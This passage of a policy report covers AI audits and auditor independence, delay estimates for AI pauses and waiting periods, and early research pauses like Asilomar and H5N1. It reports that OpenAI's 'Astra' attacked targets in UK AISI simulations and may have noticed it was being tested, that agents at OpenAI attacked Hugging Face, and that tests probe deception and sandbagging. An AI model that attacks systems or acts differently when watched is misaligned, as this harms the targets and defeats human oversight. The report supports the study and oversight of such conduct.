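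AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers meant to block this behaviour, and Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation, so the 29.2% isn't an estimate of how often the public version would attack someone. OpenAI had reported a lower rate from AISI's earlier tests, 60 in 499 runs, or 12%. Since the later figure came from a new evaluation, the increase doesn't show that Astra became more dangerous in September.

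In OpenAI's own honeypot test, Astra behaved better than Sol, but AISI found a situation in which it behaved worse. Outside testers are valuable partly because they choose different situations from the developer. AISI based its simulations on earlier incidents and thinks testers could use this method much more widely, though it warns that nobody yet has a reliable way to find kinds of failure that haven't happened before.

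The public learned of AISI's first findings on the day of the release, when OpenAI included them in the system card alongside its claim that Astra was better aligned than Sol. The findings didn't stop the release, and AISI's comparison with the earlier models came out 25 days later. OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to outside customers' use of Astra, but it attributes this to its own experience of using the model internally, so it's unclear whether AISI's findings contributed.

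AISI followed a similar schedule for the Zero Energy results, testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and publishing its findings about two weeks after the model's release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said that the public version had stricter safeguards and customers needed an additional security review for wider access.

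These findings had a clearer effect outside OpenAI. AISI shared them with the prime minister before publication, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used them to warn organisations that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. The centre advised them to disconnect any system that didn't need to be on the internet. AISI had expected to use the Zero Energy test for several months, but the models beat it on their first attempt, so AISI has to build a harder one.

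## Do auditors stay independent when the developer chooses and pays them?

An auditor who depends on a company for fees, access or future work has a reason to report what the company wants to hear. Even without a bribe, the auditor might choose milder wording, stop testing a little early, or accept an explanation they would have questioned elsewhere. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

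Evaluators of AI models can depend on developers for more than fees. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for running AI models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a press article reposted by the office of the Californian senator Jerry McNerney. The investigators analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. They still reached conclusions that were unflattering to OpenAI, so there's no sign that the credits made the report more favourable. But without the credits, METR would have had to find the money elsewhere or analyse much less of the evidence.

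### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its most polluting plants have had to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited each plant in the study three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose certification for filing inaccurate reports. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

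Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a reformed audit system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to it for two years, while the rest kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't pick a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the average cost of a proper audit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which readings would be repeated. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

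Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked plants in the ordinary system without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. One sign of invented data is a cluster of readings just inside the legal limit. The table gives the share of airborne particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
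|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of these auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The reform made these false reports about 80% less likely.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and these same firms reported more honestly when a plant couldn't choose or pay them than when it could. That's strong evidence that the problem lay in the incentives, and that finding more honest auditors wouldn't have been enough.

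About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the reformed group than among those in the ordinary group. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the trial, about one in ten plants had lost its water or electricity supply at least once as a penalty. Honest reports might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had rarely acted on them.

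Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and checks alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to be rehired.

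### Five developers instead of 473 plants

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. The incentive they studied exists in AI too, but several features that made the reform work would be hard to copy.

The market for AI audits is much smaller than the one in the Gujarat trial, where 42 audit firms were available in the first year. There are only about five frontier developers and few teams able to audit them. If three teams are qualified and one already works closely with the developer, picking one at random offers little protection. Each client also matters more to an AI auditor. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year, and a team with 15 would lose about 7% of its work if one plant left, while an AI auditor with two clients would lose half if one left.

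Back-checks also deter less when there are few audits. Suppose each audit has an independent 20% chance of being repeated. An auditor who falsifies reports on ten plants has about an 89% chance of facing at least one check, compared with 36% for one who falsifies reports on two AI developers. An AI scheme would probably need to check most audits, which would cost more and take up more of scarce experts' time.

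Pollution is also easier to check. The colleges could use the same instruments in the same places and compare their readings with the legal limit. Another team could similarly rerun an AI model's tests, but an audit also involves judgements about how a company makes decisions, and two honest auditors might interview the same staff and disagree. With only a few audits, it's hard to tell whether they differ because of bias or chance, whereas Duflo and colleagues could average over hundreds of readings.

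Central payment is the easiest part of the Gujarat trial to apply to AI audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, so covering five developers would take at least $5 million a year. That is a lot for a small public agency but very little for the developers. A government could collect the money from them as a levy without letting any of them choose its auditor. The Gujarat researchers raised the money for their pool themselves, so the trial doesn't show how a permanent levy would work.

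Paying auditors from a pooled fund wouldn't stop a developer from withholding documents or restricting what auditors can publish. Auditors would need a legal right to see the evidence, or at least a right to tell the public when a company refuses to share it.

Some advocates would rely on competition instead. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, calling for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". In Gujarat, competition helped push the price below the cost of an honest audit, because the buyers wanted lenient reports. Freedman's accountability condition is meant to prevent this. But the catastrophes that worry people most are very rare, so a lenient AI auditor could work for years before any event exposed a bad report.

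### What current rules require

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law takes effect in January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit requirement starts a year later.

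The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. An auditor checking compliance will therefore spend much of the time comparing what the company does with what it promised, and that standard may be easy to meet if the company promised little. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists civil penalties for violations, rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, and protection for employees who report problems. Private citizens can't sue under the law, so enforcement depends on the state.

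California passed two laws in September that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess AI risks. The agency must publish its criteria by January 2028, according to the text of the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A verifier may take money from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out an explicit bonus for a good report but doesn't address the problem in Gujarat, where a lenient auditor could expect more work the next year.

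The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before carrying out any audit the law covers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that auditors can't seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it, or audit a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An earlier draft would also have banned them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version dropped that ban, so auditors can apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

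| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No, it regulates the auditors |
| Who chooses and pays? | The developer hires the auditor | A company may choose and pay a verifier, but not according to the result | No central assignment; limits on conflicts of interest |
| Who may audit? | An independent third party | State-designated verifiers; other auditors can still work | Registered auditors only, from 2029 |
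| Who sees the results? | The law has rules on publication | Verifiers report yearly to the state on their methods and funding | The audited company receives the report |

These laws all leave the choice of auditor to the company. California's agency could still help keep verifiers independent by removing those that have conflicts of interest or misrepresent their findings. Verifiers must also report changes in their funding that affect their independence, which could help outsiders spot a verifier that relies heavily on a single developer.

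Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company searches for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The developer still appoints the evaluators, who test the model but don't audit the company. The exception for a failed search is realistic because there are so few evaluators, but it also gives developers less reason to help train more.

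In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes a commitment to an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether companies keep such voluntary commitments. A signatory could choose a friendly auditor and face no penalty beyond bad publicity.

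### Would government testers be more independent?

A government institute doesn't need to win a developer's business. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from scratch. It adds that a government testing requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with every new model.

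The American testing center, now known as CAISSI, is poorly placed to do that. It has no permanent leader, according to HeadTopics, which aggregates news from other outlets. A director hired in April lost the job within days, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute is now acting director. The center has released none of its regular safety assessments since August, although it may still be testing models in private.

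A government tester can also come under political pressure. According to HeadTopics, former officials said CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could alter or tone down findings to favour the technology industry. There's no public evidence that anyone has done so, but outsiders can't check findings that the center doesn't publish.

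The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out another weakness, in the executive order of June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The tests are classified, so few outside experts could catch a mistake. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the government's testing standards. These centers already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside business, so they don't rely on developers' money. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. However, the extra step would take time, and the centers would still depend on government funding.

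The 30-day scheme in the same executive order gives the government access to a covered model before trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. When the release date is close, whoever gets the model last has the least time to find a fault and get it fixed. The scheme is voluntary, so a government tester who doesn't need a developer's money may still need its cooperation.

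### Expertise, secrets and false assurance

Developers can fairly object to auditors they didn't choose, because the people who understand a frontier model best mostly work for the company that built it. An outsider assigned at random might waste weeks learning the system or miss a problem that an employee would spot. In Gujarat, by contrast, dozens of firms already knew how to take the readings. California tries to bring in some of this expertise by requiring the state to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers can help set the standards without auditing a rival or their own employer.

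The shortage of experts also makes it harder to write rules on auditors taking jobs at companies they have audited. A long ban would protect independence, but if there are only five major employers, it might discourage good people from becoming auditors. California's final rule is probably too weak, because the hope of a job can influence auditors before they formally apply. Barring lead auditors from these jobs for several months, with pay, would be a reasonable compromise.

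Random assignment would also increase the risk of leaks if it sent a different team into the company each year. Under SB 813, the agency must consider cybersecurity lapses when it decides whether to suspend a verifier. Verifiers may redact trade secrets and security details from the annual reports they file with the state, but they must describe the type of redaction where they can and keep the full information for five years.

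Official approval could also lead people to trust a bad audit. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as then drafted, arguing that AI auditing lacks objective standards. According to Citizen Portal, it warned that a registry without clear standards "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality". The Chamber represents businesses that may want to avoid regulation, but evidence from Gujarat gives its argument some support. The state certified auditors there and threatened them with penalties, yet many of their readings were false. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it mostly reviewed them as a formality.

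Supporters of the bill compared AI audits with financial audits, which businesses rely on every day. But financial audits rest on accounting standards that the profession has used for decades, and even financial audits still have the conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues note that in 2002 the United States put auditors of public companies under an independent oversight body but didn't require companies to rotate auditors, although three former heads of the financial regulator had testified in favour of mandatory rotation.

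The danger of false assurance is greatest when an audit protects a company from being sued. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that early versions of the bill would have given developers this protection. In one version, a developer whose certified model injured someone could have used the certificate as a defence. Under a later version, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. A developer could then have gained a great deal from finding a lenient certifier. The final law makes an audit relevant in such a case but not conclusive, so the injured person can still argue that the auditor was too close to the company.

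## How much would a pause of fixed length delay, and what could be done with the time?

A fixed-length pause doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is dangerous, so a lenient auditor can't undermine it by passing a dangerous one. Someone still has to check that the company stopped, and the pause has to gain enough time to be worthwhile. The time gained depends mostly on what continues during the pause. If all AI progress stopped for six months, every later advance would arrive six months later. But a company that only postpones its next training run keeps its chips, researchers and existing models, and in one forecast a six-week postponement gains two or three days.

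### What stops and what carries on

The broadest proposals would stop every developer's large training runs. A single company can postpone its own next run, as Anthropic did in November 2026, or delay only a release. It can also impose a waiting period, which delays only the use of a new model to build its successors.

In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, describe a pause that goes further than a ban on large training runs. The government would forbid companies to improve their most capable models at all, including internal ones, and could enforce this by making them use all their computing power to serve customers. The researchers see this pause as a stopgap. They also suggest a long waiting period, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps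 nine months earlier.

### The open letter of March 2023

About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the main developers. If the companies didn't agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

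The signatories also proposed how to use the time, though no leading developer paused. Developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and independent experts would check that companies followed them. Policymakers would work on new regulators, ways to track large concentrations of computing power, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. Developers could continue to work on existing systems, particularly to make them more reliable and easier to interpret.

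Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models at the time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

That's a good argument about experiments on models, but it doesn't apply to most of what the signatories wanted to do. Regulators and auditors take years to become competent, and they could have started learning without a deceptive model to study. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026, nearly three years after the letter, that only the lightest grade of audit was ready to use. But much of this work didn't need a pause. Britain and the United States announced their testing institutes within eight months of the letter, while companies kept training models.

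### Waiting before a new model helps to build the next

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asked for a law that would slow one part of AI development. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal, which would impose a waiting period on any model with significantly greater capabilities. The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

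Amodei aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors, and those build theirs, without human intervention or understanding. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

Anthropic's 14-day pause is an experiment. The commitment, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), covers each model that advances the frontier and forbids only research aimed at making future models more capable. Alignment and security work are exempt, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A new model could therefore be in use inside the company from the first day, so the pause does little to reduce the risk that it misbehaves there.

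*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter design. Nobody in the company could use a new version of a model for anything except safety testing until a minimum number of days had passed. The minimum would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The waiting period would start when the developer gave an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, so the company couldn't later swap in a different version. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

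Developers could continue training the model during the wait. If the rule also blocked training, they would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and they would accumulate improvements that they could apply all at once later.

### Six months of complete standstill

The length of task that the best models can complete has grown roughly exponentially. If it doubles every d months, a pause that stops all progress for t months means t/d fewer doublings. At the end, that length is shorter by a factor of 2^(t/d) than it would have been without the pause.

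Suppose the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every four months. If progress stops for six months, models miss 1.5 doublings, a factor of about 2.8, so they can handle tasks of about 10 hours at the end of the pause instead of 28. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives longer doubling times of seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity, which lower the factor to about 1.8 and 2.3 respectively.

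Recent progress may be faster. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If growth in task length sped up by the same factor, task length would double every three and a half months instead of every seven, and a six-month standstill would forgo about a 3.3-fold increase. The pause would still gain six months, whatever the rate of progress.

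In practice, some progress continues during a pause. If it continues at a fraction f of its normal speed, a pause of t months delays progress by t × (1 − f) months. Chip factories keep producing chips, and researchers keep finding better algorithms through smaller experiments, so the postponed training run starts with more computing power and better methods than it would have had on the original date.

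*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers one way to estimate f. In its model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of task length. A six-month restriction that did this would delay progress by three months. If task length normally doubles every four months, it would end up shorter by a factor of about 1.7 than it would have been without the restriction. The model assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need computing power. It leaves out the possibility that AI improves its own software ever faster without more chips, in which case a limit on chips would cause less delay.

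### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The AI Futures Project's model includes that kind of feedback. In it, an AI system's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of its software. Researchers make the software more efficient by running experiments, which take labour and more computing power. As AI improves, it does more of this labour and gets better at choosing experiments, so the next improvement comes sooner. A waiting period weakens this feedback because the newest AI system can't help with this research until the wait ends.

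Lifland estimates the delay until AI matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and the delay until it can automate nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's latest model themselves and estimated the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task.

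In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), two members of the group, prefer a cap on the share of computing power that a company spends on making its models more capable. They would limit that share to 15%, compared with 64% in their example of a company's present use. The rest could go to serving customers and safety research.

| Restriction | What it delays | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
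|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
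| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing for capability research | The rapid acceleration once AI automates AI research | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The waiting periods cause so little delay because companies continue their research with the previous model, which, as Gould and Bostock point out, is only slightly behind the new one. If AI help doubles the speed of a company's research, losing all of that help for 14 days would set the company back seven days. But the company loses only the difference between the new model and the previous one, so the delay is less than seven days per model.

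This also bears on an objection from Häggström, who supposes that six more generations of Claude could be enough to reach the capabilities that worry him. Six 14-day waits add up to only 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because research continues during them. The small losses accumulate, though, and they grow as AI takes over more of the research and improves faster. Using a 60-day-old model is a bigger handicap when each new model is a large improvement, which helps explain why the later milestones slip further.

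The most surprising figure is the delay of two or three days from a six-week postponement, which implies that research continues at about 93% to 95% of its normal speed. Lifland thinks the model underestimates this delay slightly. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged Anthropic's smaller research projects would make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it. These accounts are hard to compare because Amodei may have meant the date of the next model rather than the date when AI becomes dangerous.

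All the estimates are uncertain. Lifland's are medians of wide distributions, and for the 60 to 90-day wait he assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. A law that covered only significantly better models would let a company make many small improvements and use each one immediately. Gould and Bostock's figures don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both come from the same group's model. If the feedback loop in that model is wrong, all the waiting-period estimates are wrong.

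Still, only a very large error would change the main conclusion. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of 126 days is between a sixth and a third of that time.

### Catching up afterwards

A pause might achieve even less if companies speed up development when it ends. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, described how progress can jump after a natural plateau because computing has become cheaper, energy supplies have grown and skilled people have entered the field in the meantime. The same could happen after a ban on large training runs. Such a jump would also leave testers with fewer intermediate models to study before a much stronger one arrives.

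According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a restriction on training leads to rapid progress later only if someone lifts or evades it suddenly and progress can return to roughly where it would have been. Governments can make the first condition less likely by lifting the limits gradually. The second depends partly on time, because even a company with a warehouse of unused chips needs weeks or months for a large training run, and some lessons come only from large runs.

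*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that safety work is most valuable during a critical window that nobody can date in advance. If a pause ends before the window opens, companies may enter it with stockpiled chips and move through it at least as fast as they otherwise would. The essay therefore favours limits that governments can tighten or loosen, such as caps that rise at an adjustable rate. The possibility of stockpiling is also a reason to doubt that a six-month pause in 2023 would have left much extra time in 2026.

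Others fear that progress wouldn't resume. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably mean an "AI winter", a long period without funding. It's hard to see how the same pause could cause both a winter and a rapid catch-up, but pauses of different lengths might. A six-week pause didn't frighten investors. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day. The rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long pause.

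### Rivals at home and in China

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its competitors. So even if every company thinks a slowdown would be safer, none wants to go first, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains. A law binding every American developer would solve this problem within the United States, but Chinese companies could continue.

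Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down, because he thinks projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if democracies gave up more than that lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the lead at six to seven months, based on public releases, and perhaps two months more if one counts the models that American companies keep internal.

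That lead depends partly on American progress. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models (a practice called distillation) and benefit from published research, stolen secrets and training data that gets cheaper with time. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. They have about a sixteenth of the computing power of American developers.

If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies holding back their new models for an extra six months. If copying saves Chinese companies about six months, they would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. A limit on computing power or on the use of AI in research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

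An American slowdown might not hold back Chinese companies much. Anthropic says that early evidence suggests its new protections have cut the data available for distillation by 90% to 99%. If the protections keep working that well, Chinese companies are already losing much of the help they get from distillation, and a slowdown would deprive them of less. A waiting period on internal research also doesn't necessarily delay any release, so it may barely reduce the supply of models to copy.

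The estimates above suggest that a 60 to 90-day waiting period would fit within the lead, since it would delay the two milestones by two to five months. A one-year delay would exceed the lead unless China slowed too, and a delay of several years certainly would. But even a larger lead might not make a delay politically acceptable. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If they always want to be further ahead, no lead will be large enough for them to accept a delay.

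### The benefits that come later

A pause also delays whatever good the next models would do. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, mention cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour, and warn against taking a slowdown lightly. They want the United States to prepare the option of slowing down without committing to use it yet.

People could keep using existing models throughout a pause on new ones, as 80,000 Hours points out. Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers aren't using the most advanced models anyway. This argument is strong for ordinary office work but weaker for scientific research, where success may depend on having the newest model.

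Whether a pause is worth the lost benefits depends on how much safer it makes the future. Suppose a catastrophe would deprive the world of 50 years of AI's benefits. A six-month delay would make up for the benefits lost in that time if it lowered the chance of the catastrophe by one percentage point, even before counting the deaths the catastrophe would cause. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that the time would be wasted, can reasonably doubt that a pause would lower the risk that much.

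### Checking that a company has stopped

Outsiders can't currently check the dates of Anthropic's pauses. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pre-training or will see the day it starts. But an October filing to investors mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. The 14-day rule is harder to verify, because Anthropic decides whether research counts as improving capabilities or as safety work.

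A complete halt is the simplest pause to enforce. If companies may only serve customers, any large training run an inspector finds is a violation. Selective restrictions disrupt less work but require someone to classify it. Larsen and Dean would have companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. They admit that capability research is hard to define precisely. They add that without such a record, a company could follow a rule on some of its chips and hide the others.

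Embedded evaluators such as METR's team at Anthropic could check compliance with a waiting period if they can see how staff use each model. For an international pause, inspectors could start by checking the chips. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier AI needs a lot of computing power from a specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage over anyone who wants to cheat.

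### Two weeks, six months or ten years

A waiting period also guarantees testers some time with each new model before it starts shaping the next one, a benefit that the estimates of delay don't capture. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and found that too short to conclude much. The table roughly estimates what might fit into longer periods, based mostly on how long similar work has taken.

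| Time available | Work that could fit | Work that probably couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | More thorough tests for deception; a few simulations in which agents work for days | A trial with human novices; major changes to security |
| Six weeks to three months | Security repairs; expert attacks on a company's internal monitoring; a light audit | A deep audit; new methods for detecting sandbagging |
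| Six months to a year | A trial with novices; a moderately deep audit; several rounds of changing how a model is trained and testing the result | Continuous auditing of a whole company; international inspections |
| Several years | Those audits and inspections; perhaps a much better understanding of how AI systems acquire their aims | Nobody knows |

Some failures also take time to appear. At OpenAI, the agents attacked Hugging Face three days after one of them set up the message board. A two-week test could have caught something similar, but not behaviour that emerges only after a month of continuous work. annawang expects problems with groups of agents, long tasks and memory to become harder to find quickly, and suggests lengthening the wait as models improve.

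Security work seems to suit a pause of weeks. During its delay, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reports. That count comes from the company and doesn't measure how serious the issues were. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, according to UA.News, and began training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters. It could in principle have done this work without a delay, but the delay freed people to do it.

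It is much harder to predict how long alignment research would take. Amodei thinks today's models are finally good enough to study, and that a year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the danger. But Lifland doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

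Neither can prove his estimate, because nobody has aligned such a system before. But Amodei's position needs more support than he has given it. Mowshowitz observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts AI can be built safely and promises to stop if he comes to believe otherwise, but doesn't explain why he believes it can or how he would notice that he was wrong. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more worried. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, however long that takes.

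Lifland concludes that if the work needs many years, the United States and China would probably have to slow down together, because the American lead is far too short to provide that much time. The AI Futures Project describes how they might do this in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

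In September 2026 neither government seemed close to such an agreement. President Trump said he wanted to keep leading China, and Beijing called the American companies' appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This is much less than a ten-year slowdown, but it would be useful to anyone trying to negotiate one.

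## What happened when research was actually paused?

Some biology research was deliberately paused in 1974, 2012 and 2014, and AI companies halted some of their own work several times in 2026. These pauses are closer to case studies than to experiments, because nobody arranged for a comparable group of researchers to keep working.

### The moratorium before Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA) and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that an ordinary gut bacterium could end up with genes from a cancer virus. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

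In their letter, Berg and his colleagues set no end date for the pause. They asked researchers to wait until someone had assessed the hazards better or found a way to stop the altered bacteria from spreading. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, and working groups spent the months before it drafting proposals.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They replaced the moratorium with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment, and kept a few of the most dangerous experiments off limits. Most of the deferred work could resume after about seven months. Some had to wait longer because it required bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which nobody had yet bred. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the researchers it funded in June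 1976.

Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had complied with the moratorium. Complying was easy because the moratorium covered a narrow set of experiments that few laboratories could do, and no company was selling anything made that way. Competition soon put pressure on the rules that came afterward. In 1977 *Science* reported that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to clone the insulin gene, had used a ring of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it.

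### Sixty days that became a year

In late 2011, two teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on research that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. Other work on the virus continued. The researchers wanted time to explain the benefits of the paused research and to let governments and international bodies discuss its risks.

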